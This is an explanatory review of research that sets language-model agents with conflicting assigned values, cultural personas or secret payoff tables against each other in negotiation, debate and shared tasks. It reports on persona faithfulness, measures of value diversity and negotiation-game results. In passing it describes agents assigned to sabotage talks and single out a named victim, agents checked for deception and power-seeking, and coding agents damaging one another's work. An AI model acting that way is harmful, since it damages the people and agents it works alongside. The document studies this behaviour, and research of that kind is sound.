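# Experiments That Set Language-Model Agents with Conflicting Assigned Values Against Each Other

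## What these experiments are and how conflict is built into them

In conflict experiments with language-model agents, researchers give two or more AI agents opposing values, cultural identities, interests or tasks, and record what the agents do when they negotiate, debate or share work. Some researchers want to use agents as cheap stand-ins for human populations, so they want each agent to argue as a particular farmer or pensioner would. Others study the agents for their own sake, because companies have begun to let agents act for people who may disagree with one another.

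### Agents, models and personas

A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text in response to its input. An agent is a language model run in a loop, with instructions, memory and often tools, so it can act as well as answer. A surrounding program shows the model its situation, carries out the action the model picks, such as sending a message or editing a file, shows it the result, and repeats. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares the model's role in an agent to the brain's role in human action, in that it makes behaviour possible without determining it.

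Each agent runs on a language model, called its underlying model, and several agents may share one. People steer an agent mainly through its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any conversation starts. The system prompt often contains a persona, an identity for the agent to adopt, such as a nationality, job or character.

According to *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agents differ only in their underlying model, their surrounding program and the text in front of them. An experimenter who wants two copies of one model to disagree therefore usually gives them different text. The model already has tendencies from its developer's training, called trained dispositions. A priority that the experimenter adds is called an assigned value, and it may or may not override those dispositions.

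Agents with different priorities already interact outside experiments. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude interviewed each participant about what they were selling, their asking prices and how they liked to bargain, and the answers went into a custom system prompt for that person's agent. The agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals in shared chat channels, and their owners then met in person to swap the goods. Those agents all ran on Anthropic's models, but agents from different companies can interact too. *Who Governs the Machine?* (Kurtz and Krawiecka, 2026) describes the Agent-to-Agent protocol, which Google published in April 2025 to let agents find one another and hand over tasks across organisations. Each agent publishes a card listing its capabilities and login requirements. As the paper describes it, the card has no entry for whose interests the agent serves.

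### Value conflict and goal conflict

Suppose two agents work on the program that a clinic uses to book appointments. Both value reliability above everything else. One has instructions to rewrite the program in the language Rust, the other to rewrite it in Go, and the clinic will run only one version. This is a goal conflict because only one agent can finish its task, even though they would agree on what makes a good program.

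In a value conflict, agents rank outcomes differently because they care about different things. For example, both agents might have the same task of deciding what the booking program should record and who may read it. One ranks privacy above openness and wants the program to delete visit histories after a month. The other ranks openness first and wants patients, doctors and auditors to see everything.

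The clinic could end the conflict over languages by withdrawing one instruction or giving each agent its own copy of the program. Neither step would help with the conflict over records, and the same two agents would probably disagree again at the next clinic. So a result about one kind of conflict may not apply to the other. Researchers create conflict in five main ways: value profiles, cultural personas, secret payoffs, incompatible tasks, and mixtures of models from different developers.

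### Value profiles and Schwartz's circle

A value profile is a statement of how much weight a person or an agent gives to each of several values. Most researchers who use one take it from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Schwartz, in *Basic Human Values*, defines values as desirable goals that hold across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. He identifies ten of them and arranges them in a circle. Neighbours on the circle have similar motives, and values on opposite sides pull against each other. Going round the circle, with tradition and conformity sharing one slice:

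| Value | What it aims at | Region of the circle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-direction | Thinking and choosing for oneself | Openness to change |
| Stimulation | Novelty and challenge | Openness to change |
| Hedonism | One's own pleasure | Openness to change and self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | Self-enhancement |
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | Self-enhancement |
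| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | Conservation |
| Conformity | Restraint of acts that upset others or break rules | Conservation |
| Tradition | Commitment to inherited custom and religion | Conservation |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | Self-transcendence |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people, and of nature | Self-transcendence |

On Schwartz's circle of values, openness to change is opposite conservation, and self-enhancement is opposite self-transcendence. (Openness to change means a taste for independence and novelty, and is unrelated to the openness about records in the clinic.) Pursuing novelty tends to undermine old customs, and pursuing personal success often gets in the way of helping others. Schwartz (2022) adds that people do pursue competing values, but not in a single act. Samples from 67 nations support the circular structure,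 though individuals differ greatly in which values they put first. Several recent works use a finer version, including *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), which divides the same circle into 19 values.

The circle gives experimenters ready-made pairs of opposed values. It also lets them create conflict without giving either agent bad values, since *Model vs. User* (2026) describes opposing values as trade-offs between equally desirable orientations. *A Game-Theoretic Negotiation Framework for Cross-Cultural Consensus in LLMs* (2025) recommends the same structure for judging whether debating models have reached a consensus.

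In *Human Values Matter*, for example, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulate a community called CIVA. It starts with 25 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4o in the main experiments. Each simulated day, an agent can choose a factory to work in, send messages, give resources away or attack a neighbour. An agent that cannot cover its daily consumption drops out of the population. The researchers use prompt text to strengthen or suppress one Schwartz value, and they vary the share of agents treated this way from none to all in steps of 25 percentage points.

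This design isolates one value at a time, which few others do, but the model keeps its trained disposition. Telling a model to be benevolent may change little if its developer has already trained it that way, so the researchers measure how far each instruction shifts the agents. In the mixed communities, when half the agents receive extra weight on power, the other half keep the model's defaults. The experiment therefore sets power against GPT-4o's default behavior, not against universalism or benevolence, which sit opposite it on the circle.

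Further training could in principle instill a profile more deeply than a prompt does. *Model vs. User* cites several works that have shifted models this way, but notes that training fixes the profile permanently, while a prompt lets researchers give opposite profiles to two copies of the same model.

### Cultural personas and the World Values Survey

The second scheme comes from the World Values Survey, which has polled people in almost a hundred countries since 1981. The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel reduced the answers to two axes. According to the World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023), the axis from traditional to secular-rational values measures how important religious doctrine is in a society. The axis from survival to self-expression values measures how free people are from kinship obligations when they plan their lives. The Institute for Futures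 Studies' *World Values Survey* describes the axes more loosely, associating traditional values with respect for authority and self-expression values with trust and self-realisation.

Inglehart and Welzel drew up these axes to describe differences between societies, but Atif, Saha and Choudhury (2026) apply them to individuals in *The Failure Happens Before the Drift*. They turned about 1,200 real respondents from eight cultural regions into personas, each with an invented name and a 100-word biography covering details such as age, religion and work. They used the respondent's answers to ten survey questions to score the persona high, medium or low on each axis. They also randomly assigned each persona a communication style, which set how persuasive and how receptive it was. The researchers then paired personas from different cultures to discuss claims on subjects such as water limits for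 farmers and the retirement age, with each discussion lasting about 15 turns.

A persona like this combines several elements, which makes the results hard to interpret. If an agent with a "traditional" score argues like a secular one, the cause may be the score, the biography, the speaking style or the model's own assumptions about what such people think. Atif and colleagues reran part of the simulation without the demographic details to separate some of these causes. Random pairing doesn't guarantee conflict, because two personas from different continents may hold much the same values. Each agent also received instructions at every turn to infer the other's values and consider whether to win the other over, reminders that an agent doing an ordinary job would not have.

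### Payoffs, tasks and mixed models

*Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) creates conflict with numbers, as economists and negotiation teachers have long done. Six agents represent the stakeholders in a project such as an airport: the company that proposes it, a funder with a veto, environmentalists, and others who stand to gain or lose. They negotiate over five issues with three to five options each, which makes 720 possible deals. Each agent has a secret table of points for the options. Its score for a deal is the sum of its points on the five issues, up to 100, and it should refuse any deal that scores below its minimum. A deal passes if it meets the minimums of at least five of the six agents, including the company and the funder. About 55 of the 720 deals meet this condition.

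When a table of points defines an agent's goals, the researcher knows exactly what the agent should want, which is impossible with a value described in words. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) applies this approach to 160 buyer-and-seller tasks and scores each side's share of the greatest joint gain available. But a table of points gives an agent interests, which it can pursue without valuing anything beyond the points. The method also doesn't control for arithmetic errors, which can look very much like concessions. In Abdelnabi and colleagues' tests, between 19 and 27 per cent of the deals that GPT-3.5 agents proposed fell below the agents' own minimum, against less than 4 per cent for GPT-4. Trained dispositions were less of a problem than one might expect, as GPT-4 agents argued for or against strong environmental protection in line with their points.

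In the purest form of goal conflict, agents are given incompatible tasks but no assigned values. Anthropic, for instance, told three copies of one model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. The copies have the same trained dispositions, but how well they work together can vary. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes more than 650 programming tasks for pairs of agents, chosen because the two agents' work was likely to conflict. These agents were supposed to collaborate and could message each other, but they still coordinated badly. Damaged work is therefore weak evidence of hostility unless the agents' messages or commands show intent.

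In the remaining method, researchers put models from different developers into one group, without assigning values or opposed tasks, and let any differences in trained disposition emerge. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) did this with four companies' models in a simulated town. Of the five methods, this is the closest to what would happen if real products interacted. It is also the least controlled, because the models differ in planning, tool use and style as well as in whatever might be called values.

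### Outcomes and how researchers measure them

Four outcomes recur in this literature:

- Compromise is an agreement in which each side gives up something and each gets at least its minimum.
- Deference means that an agent adopts another's position because the other holds it, and not because of the reasons given.
- Polarisation means that a group's positions move apart into opposed camps.
- Sabotage means that an agent deliberately damages or blocks another agent's work.

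Published success rates do not always match these definitions. In the airport game, a five-party deal counts as a success even though the sixth party may end up below its minimum, so only the six-party rate measures compromise in the strict sense.

The oldest way to measure an agent's values is to give it a questionnaire written for people. CIVA used the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which briefly describes different people and asks how closely the respondent resembles each one. Questionnaires are easy to run, and their results can be compared with human data. But they record what an agent states in isolation, and Atif and colleagues object that this doesn't show whether the agent will express the value in conversation or keep it when others disagree. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) addresses a similar concern by placing agents in working software environments where two values conflict and the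 agent has to act.

A second language model can instead read the transcripts and judge them. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5-thinking to look for deception and power-seeking in CIVA, and Abdelnabi and colleagues used GPT-4 to detect agents that leaked their secret scores. A model can judge thousands of conversations and behaviour that no questionnaire covers, but it has its own trained dispositions. After each discussion in the cultural simulation, a model summarises what happened and estimates the effect on the agent's values. That summary goes into the agent's memory for the next discussion, so a mistaken estimate could help cause the change it describes.

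Logged actions avoid the judge altogether. CIVA's main measure is the average population over the run divided by the starting population:

$$\text{nAUP} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{N_t}{N_0}$$

where $N_t$ is the number of agents on day $t$ and $T$ is the number of days. A score of 1 means that the community kept its original size on average. The same logs yield counts of cooperation and betrayal, and negotiation games yield each party's points. Such figures are hard to dispute, but they say little about motive. An agent that accepts 60 points after opening at 90 may have compromised, deferred or added up wrongly, and the final deal is identical in all three cases.

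## Whether an agent really holds the values it is given

A researcher who tells an agent to put privacy first can't assume that it will. Atif and colleagues therefore distinguish instantiation, which means that an agent expresses its assigned value from the start, from retention, which means that it keeps expressing that value through repeated interaction. Both concern behaviour, so neither depends on whether a language model can care about anything.

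Without instantiation, meaning that the agents take on their assigned values, there is no value conflict to study. Suppose the clinic's two agents run on a model whose training makes it favour openness, and the instruction to put privacy first has little effect. Both agents argue for open records and agree within three messages. They never disagreed, though the transcript looks like a quick compromise or like deference by the privacy agent. A failure of retention, in which an agent takes on its value but later drops it, does less damage because the conflict did exist, and the researcher can look for when and why it ended.

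### How often personas fail at the start

Atif and colleagues tested both properties in their cultural simulation, which had 1,238 personas, 3,895 conversations and 15 topics. They ran it on three models: GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model that anyone can download. Each persona had about six conversations, which averaged just under ten turns instead of the planned 15 or so.

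Another Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged where each persona fell on a five-point scale for each cultural axis, for example from strongly traditional through balanced to strongly secular. It judged each persona twice, once from its first two conversations and once from its whole conversation history.

The early rating shows whether the persona was faithful to its assigned values. Under the strict rule, a persona with a traditional assignment passes only if the judge rates it as leaning or strongly traditional. Under the lenient rule, a rating of "balanced" also passes. A persona has drifted if its overall rating differs from its early one.

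| Underlying model | Faithful at the start (strict) | Faithful at the start (lenient) | Later drift (strict) | Later drift (lenient) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 44.2% | 52.5% | 1.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.6% | 47.5% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 32.1% | 37.1% | 6.4% | 2.4% |

On all three models, more than half of the personas failed the strict test. This is a more serious problem for a study of conflict, which needs both agents to express their assigned values. If the two agents' failures are independent, both do so in only about 20 per cent of GPT-4o pairs (0.442 × 0.442) and 10 per cent of Gemma pairs.

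Low drift does not show that agents held their assigned values, because a persona that starts with the wrong values and keeps them also counts as stable. The design may also have lowered the measured drift. At every turn, the prompt included a reminder that values are "deeply ingrained" and need time and repeated engagement to change. The judge produced the early and overall ratings in a single reading, which may have made them more alike. The two ratings also overlapped, since the first two conversations made up about a third of the average history. Even so, drift would have to be several times the measured rate to matter as much as the failures at the start.

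### Persuasive styles, biographies and lost moderates

Atif and colleagues used a regression to find out which personas failed. A persuasive communication style was the strongest consistent predictor of unfaithfulness, with odds ratios of 3.26 for Gemma, 3.29 for Gemini and 5.04 for GPT-4o. If half of the GPT-4o personas with the comparison style were unfaithful, an odds ratio of 5.04 would mean that about 83 per cent of otherwise similar persuasive personas were unfaithful.

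Because the researchers assigned styles at random, differences in background are unlikely to explain this result. They conjecture that an instruction to persuade activates general habits of argument from the model's training, which compete with the persona. The judge may also find it harder to identify an agent's values when the agent is trying to win. Either explanation is a problem for experiments on debate and negotiation, where agents are usually told to persuade.

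Biographical detail also seems to make agents less faithful to their assigned values. When Atif and colleagues removed it and left only the value scores, strict faithfulness rose to 71 per cent for GPT-4o, 68.3 per cent for Gemini and 39 per cent for Gemma. This may be because the biographies came from real people, who often don't fit the stereotype of their age, country or religion, so a model that relies on the stereotype will contradict their scores.

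But the rerun covered only 82 personas, so each percentage has a margin of error of roughly ten points. That could explain Gemma's gain of seven points, but not the gains of more than 20 points in the other two models. The researchers also chose the 82 to cover all combinations of values evenly, which the full sample did not, so part of the improvement may come from the different mix.

In the full simulation, 19.8 per cent of personas started out moderate, with a balanced score on both axes. By the final rating, that share had fallen to 13.0 per cent with GPT-4o, 7.7 per cent with Gemini and 6.6 per cent with Gemma. The share of personas that were both traditional and survival-minded grew from 10.3 per cent to 18.4, 37.2 and 39.2 per cent with the same three models. Drift was rare, so most of this change must have been present from the first conversations. Some combinations that were rare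 in the survey sample, such as secular values with a survival outlook, also became more common.

A possible explanation comes from Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*. They changed one trait of a simulated user, such as appetite for risk, and checked whether this shifted choices that should not depend on it, such as the colour of a phone case. They tested five models on 477 constructed situations and counted a shift when the probability of a choice moved by more than 15 percentage points. Changing the appetite for risk shifted the colour choice in at most 3.6 per cent of situations when the prompt stated a colour preference, but in 37.7 to 76.3 per cent, depending on the model, when the prompt stated that the user had no preference.

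A balanced score is much like having no preference, so a firm score on one axis may shift a balanced score on the other. That would fit the largest movement in the cultural simulation, from traditional and balanced to traditional and survival-minded. It doesn't explain why personas that were balanced on both axes moved the same way. The topics may have contributed, since the judge's instructions describe survival values as a concern with economic and physical security, and almost anyone who discusses unemployment benefits or crop prices will sound concerned with security.

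The regression fits this reading. Personas assigned survival had the lowest odds of unfaithfulness on every model. Some may have passed only because the model would have talked the same way without any assignment.

All these figures depend on the judge, Gemini 3 Flash, which Atif and colleagues chose after two people had rated 40 of the same conversations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.41 with the human raters, compared with 0.10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It agreed much better with one rater (0.67) than with the other (0.35), so a different judge could well have produced different percentages. The judge's prompt also contained details about the participant that a blind rater would not have seen. Atif and colleagues treat the percentages as approximate and base their conclusion on the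 contrast between frequent early failure and rare later change, which appears in all three models.

### Measuring how far apart the agents are

Faithfulness is how closely each agent matches its own assigned values. A conflict also requires the agents to differ from one another, and *Beyond Alignment* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured those differences directly across 19 national cultures and 18 models. Its personas were much less detailed than those used by Atif and colleagues. The prompt named a country and told the agent to answer according to the typical values of its culture. Each agent answered 223 questions from the World Values Survey.

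For two agents with answers $x$ and $y$ to $K$ questions, the distance between them is

$$d(x,y)=\sqrt{\frac{(x_1-y_1)^2+\dots+(x_K-y_K)^2}{\Delta_1^2+\dots+\Delta_K^2}}$$

where $\Delta_k$ is the largest possible difference on question $k$, which is 3 on a four-point question. Suppose that one agent answers (1, 1, 4) to three four-point questions and another answers (4, 2, 4). The differences are 3, 1 and 0, so the squares add up to 10. The largest possible total is 9 + 9 + 9 = 27, which gives

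$$d=\sqrt{10/27}\approx 0.61$$

A distance of 0 means identical answers, and a distance of 1 means answers at opposite ends of the scale on every question. Squaring gives large disagreements more weight, so the first question accounts for nine-tenths of the total in this example. A group's pairwise diversity is the average distance over all its pairs, and Xu and colleagues report it on a scale from 0 to 100.

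The main experiments used five agents: Brazilian, Chinese, Mexican, Nigerian and New Zealander. The human reference, calculated from the most common answer to each question in each country, was 44.07. Groups running on a single model all scored lower, from 20.44 with Qwen2.5-32B to 36.12 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models did not reliably do better. GPT-5.4 scored 25.06, below the older GPT-5 mini at 31.43.

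Even these scores include some differences that have nothing to do with culture. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, so two agents with identical prompts can give different answers. To estimate the size of this effect, Xu and colleagues made all five agents Chinese and repeated the measurement on nine models. Diversity should then have been close to zero, but it ranged from 4.57 to 15.21. (Those figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives the lower end as 6.98.)

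The researchers conclude that the agents' real diversity is probably lower than the reported scores, but they warn against subtracting the noise score directly. Because the formula squares differences, independent noise adds to the squared distance. For a group with a score of 25 and a noise score of 10, the part due to culture would be roughly $\sqrt{25^2-10^2}\approx 23$, rather than the 15 that direct subtraction gives. Correcting for noise therefore widens the gap to the human reference somewhat, but most of the measured diversity remains.

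Xu and colleagues also calculated alignment, meaning how closely each agent's answers match the most common answers in its own country. Across the 18 groups, diversity and alignment hardly correlated (r = −0.12), but with so few groups the 95 per cent interval runs from −0.56 to 0.37, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. Agents on Grok 3 stayed fairly close to their countries' answers but also to one another's, whereas agents on Gemini 2.5 Pro differed more from one another but matched their countries less closely. Someone planning a conflict experiment has to check both diversity and alignment, because agents can disagree strongly over values that nobody assigned to them.

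Giving each agent a different underlying model did little to fix the problem. Xu and colleagues tried all 1.89 million ways of assigning 18 models to the five cultures, and the most diverse combination gained only 1.65 points. Choosing different cultures didn't help much either. They tried every set of five from the 19 cultures on three recent models, and the best sets scored between 29.2 and 35.5.

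Contact between the agents reduced diversity further. In the interaction experiment, each agent saw how the other four had answered a question before it answered again. After one round, diversity had fallen in every group, by 1.27 points on average, while alignment had generally risen slightly. None of the six groups followed for five rounds returned to its starting level, and many continued to decline. The agents saw only answers and no reasons, so persuasion by argument cannot explain the fall. But the prompt invited them to consider the other answers, which may have encouraged them to change their own. As in the cultural simulation, the groups lost little diversity during interaction compared with their shortfall beforehand, which was about eight points even for the best group.

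Huang and colleagues (2025) study how value diversity shapes the dynamics of a whole community. Xu and colleagues looked for its practical effects in a simpler setting, participatory budgeting, where citizens vote on how to spend public money. Each of five agents chose four of 13 projects, on subjects such as public safety, green energy and migrant integration, and did this 20 times, for a total of 400 votes per group. With Claude Opus 4.7, the five cultures with the lowest diversity concentrated their votes on a few projects, while the five with the highest diversity spread theirs more widely. Two other models showed the same pattern. But the groups contained different cultures, so, as Xu and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The agents also voted separately and didn't have to agree on anything.

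### When the survey and the conversation disagree

Xu and colleagues used survey answers and Atif and colleagues used conversations, but the two could conflict. An agent assigned traditional values might give traditional answers to every survey question, then argue in its first discussion that religion and family should have no influence on policy. It would then be unclear whether the agent holds its assigned values.

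Such mismatches are probably common. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) gave seven models demographic personas such as "elderly" or "right-wing" and compared the resulting shifts in values with real differences between groups of Europeans. A score of 1 meant that the shifts went in the same direction, 0 that they were unrelated and −1 that they were opposite. The average score was 0.60 on a 40-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The researchers also measured how likely the models were to produce various replies to everyday requests for advice, using replies that human raters had helped link to particular values. The average score on this measure was −0.03.

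Part of the reason may be that models can usually identify which value a questionnaire item measures, but almost never can for the everyday replies, as Song and colleagues found. Their test used fixed replies and demographic personas, so an explicit instruction such as "put tradition first" may carry over better. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports a similar result for personality, with models' self-reported traits only weakly predicting their behaviour in four tasks.

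In *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025) surveyed agents separately about topics such as taxes, remote work and Coca-Cola versus Pepsi, and asked how open each agent was to changing its mind. They then paired the agents for conversation, and a judge model scored their agreement from 1 to 5.

The surveys only partly predicted how much the agents would agree. Agreement averaged 3.76 between agents with the same preference and 1.90 between those with opposite preferences. But when the researchers told both agents to take a firm stance, agreement between opposed agents rose by 0.20 instead of falling. Among the most strongly opposed pairs, the agents that described themselves as least open to persuasion agreed the most. Pairs that shared a dislike also agreed less than pairs that shared a liking (2.6 against 4.8).

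These figures come from one model, Gemma 3 12B, but the pattern was general, and no more than one of the nine models passed any of the four stricter tests. All nine were small, so larger models may do better. Still, an experimenter who uses the firm-stance instruction to sharpen a conflict could get more agreement instead and mistake it for compromise.

In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (2025), simulated people's dialogue was consistent with their prompts and with itself, but less consistent with their answers to direct questions. An agent that changes its stated view may also still hold the original one. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) examined the internal activity of models that gave in to a majority on factual questions, and found that the models still represented the premise behind their original answer. It is unknown whether the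 same is true of values.

In an experiment on conversation, whether an agent holds its assigned value should be judged by what it says in conversation. The traditional agent in the example has not instantiated its value, whatever it answered in the survey, because it never defends tradition to the other agent. If it had defended tradition for several discussions and then stopped, that would be a failure of retention, and the next step would be to investigate why it changed.

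The judge has to distinguish an agent's values from its positions on particular proposals. At the clinic, the privacy agent might want to keep a permanent log of everyone who opens a patient's file, to help catch people who look without permission. The proposal alone could look like support for openness, so the judge would need to read the agent's reasons to tell which value it is defending.

### What a manipulation check must show

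Psychologists have long faced a similar problem. If a film meant to frighten people strikes them as silly, an experimenter who doesn't notice will draw the wrong conclusion about fear. A manipulation check measures whether the treatment had its intended effect, in this case fear. *The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction*, a meta-analysis of studies on moral judgement, points out that a null result is ambiguous without such a check. The treatment may have had its intended effect without changing the outcome, or it may not have had that effect at all.

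The usual way to check is to ask, but Hauser, Ellsworth and Gonzalez (2018) warn in *Are Manipulation Checks Necessary?* that asking can change the result. In one experiment they cite, people who rated their own anger had different cardiovascular responses to a provocation from people who did not. They recommend behavioural measures and pilot tests instead.

Something similar could happen with agents, since a question about privacy and the agent's answer become part of the text that shapes its next action. Researchers can avoid this by questioning a separate copy of the agent, which they can't do with a human participant. Repeated measurement needs the same care. For example, *ValueFlow* (2026) has agents answer ten yes-or-no questions about a value at every step of an interaction. This tracks retention closely but could also reinforce the value if the answers stay in the agent's input.

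Many experiments with agents do much less to check whether the agents hold their assigned values. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) relied on earlier questionnaire results to validate the personality prompts for its conversations, which is a weak basis given what Song and colleagues found. *The Effect of Belief Boxes and Open-mindedness on Persuasion* (2025) also cites Baltaji and colleagues (2024) on how unstable personas are in groups.

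Before reading any outcome as a result of value conflict, a researcher needs evidence on several points, which the clinic example can illustrate:

- **Expression in the right setting.** Copies of the privacy agent should defend privacy in trial discussions about records, according to a judge that doesn't know their assignment and that agrees reasonably well with human raters.
- **An effect of the instruction.** They should do so more than copies with no assigned value. Otherwise the model's trained disposition may explain the behaviour.
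- **A real difference between the sides.** The distance between the privacy and openness agents should clearly exceed the distance between two copies with identical instructions.
- **No large side effects.** The instruction should not also change how cautious, talkative or agreeable the agent is. Self-reports are a poor guide here, because the models that Ren and colleagues tested often reported a neutral preference correctly while their choices shifted.
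- **Retention up to the outcome.** The judge should rate each agent's messages and actions throughout the real discussion, so that the researcher knows whether the conflict still existed when the agents agreed, split or damaged each other's work.

If the agents don't hold their assigned values at the start, their agreement is evidence about the underlying model, not about how agents settle a value conflict. Checking this is simpler in experiments that use secret tables of points, because the researcher can calculate whether each proposal serves the agent that makes it. Some agents fail even this simpler check, including the GPT-3.5 negotiators in the airport game.

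## When negotiating agents reach a compromise

In a compromise, each side gives something up but still gets at least its minimum. In a game with points, this minimum usually depends on what the side would get if the talks failed, which negotiation teachers call its best alternative to a negotiated agreement.

Other outcomes can look like a compromise in a transcript. In a capitulation, one side accepts less than its minimum, or gives way on everything while the other concedes nothing. Splitting every issue evenly looks fair but may leave both sides short of what they need. Vague wording can also hide a disagreement. The clinic's two agents could agree to "treat patient records responsibly" without either giving anything up, and the dispute would return as soon as someone had to decide whether to delete a visit history. In *Learning to Negotiate*, Anantaprayoon, Babina and colleagues (2026)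 told their judge model to reject vague principles without specific actions, unwilling capitulation, and agreements to disagree.

### Trading across two issues

Suppose a builder wants to put up a block of flats and negotiates with the residents next door over its height and the hours of construction work. The builder gives height 80 of its 100 points and hours 20. The residents give height 20 and hours 80. Each side needs at least 55 points. Let $h$ be the share of the height issue that goes the builder's way, from 0 to 1, and $t$ the same for hours. The scores are then

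$$\text{builder}=80h+20t,\qquad \text{residents}=20(1-h)+80(1-t)$$

Meeting halfway on both issues gives each side 50 points, so both should refuse. If the builder gets the height it wants and the residents set the hours, each side gets 80, losing 20 points on the issue it cares less about.

A deal is Pareto efficient if no party can gain without another losing. The 80–80 deal passes this test, but so does a deal that nobody would call a compromise:

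| Deal | Builder | Residents | Compromise? | Pareto efficient? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Builder gets its way on both issues | 100 | 0 | No | Yes |
| Both issues halved | 50 | 50 | No | No |
| Each side gets three-quarters of its main issue and a quarter of the other | 65 | 65 | Yes | No |
| Each side gets all of its main issue | 80 | 80 | Yes | Yes |
| Builder gets all of height and a quarter of hours | 85 | 60 | Yes | Yes |

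The builder's total victory is Pareto efficient because any change would leave the builder worse off. The 65–65 deal is a compromise, but each side would get 15 more points from the 80–80 deal. Pareto efficiency doesn't rank 80–80 against 85–60, so two skilled negotiators would still have reason to disagree over which to choose.

The trade works only because the two sides rank the issues differently. If the residents also gave height 80 and hours 20, the two scores would add up to 100 for every possible deal, so no deal could give both sides 55 and walking away would be the right result. The clinic's two coding agents, told to write one program in different languages, are in much the same position and would need another solution, such as a truce or a contest of performance.

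### Six parties and one final proposal

The six-party negotiation game of Abdelnabi and colleagues requires this kind of trade. In its base version, the agents negotiate plans for a sports complex. The company behind the project opens with its ideal deal. The agents then speak one at a time for 24 turns, in shuffled order, and each sees only the last six messages. On its turn, an agent works out its scores in a private scratchpad, then publicly backs an earlier deal or proposes a new one. The company makes a final proposal at the end.

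In the cooperative version, the researchers tell every agent that any deal above its minimum is better than no deal. In the greedy version, they tell one or more agents to get as many points as they can while still aiming for an agreement. The third version includes a saboteur, which scores more if the talks collapse than it could from any deal. The researchers tell it to isolate one party by pushing for deals that this party will oppose but others might support. They either name the victim or let the saboteur choose.

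GPT-4 agents reached a five-party deal in 81 per cent of cooperative games and a six-party deal in 33 per cent. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they depended heavily on the prompt. When the agents were also prompted to score the earlier deals and list several candidates before choosing, they reached a five-party deal in only 15 per cent of games, because they tended to pick deals that suited themselves.

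Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, reran the cooperative game on 14 other models. The best were two models that DeepSeek had distilled from its reasoning model R1, which means that it trained them on the larger model's output. They reached five-party deals in 95 and 90 per cent of games and six-party deals in 55 and 65 per cent. The researchers also repeated the greedy and saboteur versions on two models. The table gives the percentage of games that ended in a five-party deal, with the six-party rate in brackets where all six parties want a deal:

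| Version | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All cooperative | 81 (33) | 55 (5) | 85 (0) |
| Greedy environmentalists | 57 (30) | 80 (10) | 95 (0) |
| Greedy company | 27 (9) | 45 (5) | 50 (5) |
| All greedy | 26 (11) | 50 (0) | 15 (5) |
| Saboteur chooses its victim | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| Saboteur with a named victim | 58 | 70 | 85 |

None of Qwen2.5-72B's successful cooperative games ended in a compromise among all six parties, because every deal left one of them below its minimum.

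Greed did the most damage when the company was greedy, which makes sense because the company writes the final proposal. The effect of a saboteur is less clear. With GPT-4, success fell from 81 per cent to about 60. Part of that fall may come from the scoring, because a deal in the saboteur games had to satisfy all five other parties, while a deal in the cooperative game could leave out any one party without a veto. Success did not fall with Qwen2.5-72B, and it rose with GPT-4o mini. Each figure comes from about 20 games, so a margin of error of 20 points either way is normal, which is too wide to read much into any rise.

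A saboteur can harm another agent without preventing a deal. Abdelnabi and colleagues found that a named victim ended up with a lower score, especially when the saboteur's interests matched those of the company and the funder. When the saboteur opposed the majority, the other agents often ignored it and repeated what most of the group wanted.

### How much negotiation the game involves

García, Hájková and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness*, raised the more basic objection that the agents in the six-party game never vote on the final proposal. The software compares each party's score with its minimum and records a yes or a no, so the other five agents can influence the result only by persuading the company.

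García and colleagues removed the agents' messages to test whether they made any difference. A single agent playing the company read the public description of the game, thought about it once and proposed a deal. With GPT-4o mini, this produced a five-party deal in nine of ten games (90 per cent), compared with 80 per cent when all six agents talked. An agent can infer a lot from the description, since anyone can guess that an environmental group will oppose permanent damage to wildlife. The result shows that a high success rate is possible without talk, but ten games are too few to prove that talk is useless.

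The game is also not a good test of whether agents find efficient deals. García and colleagues counted 77 acceptable deals in the base game, up from the original 55, because they corrected an error in the code. Of these, 62 were already Pareto efficient, so agents that had found an acceptable deal usually couldn't improve it for one party without making another worse off. García and colleagues draw this conclusion for the games in general, but their figures for one of the four versions don't fit it. Only 34 of that version's 89 acceptable deals were efficient, so most could have been improved for at least one party without hurting the others.

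Carrasco Pollo and colleagues add that the scoring program makes success easier by lowering the company's minimum by ten points. They also wrote a simple program, without a language model, in which each party in turn changes the options until it reaches its own minimum. This program produced six-party deals in 47 per cent of base games, more than GPT-4 did. The ranking of models also changed between versions of the game. Mistral-Small succeeded in 80 per cent of base games but in none of the games in another version, where GPT-4 had succeeded in 86 per cent.

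These results suggest that the game measures how well one agent can work out a package that a group will accept. A model with that skill could help people settle disputes, but the game gives weak evidence about whether agents with opposed interests will make concessions to each other.

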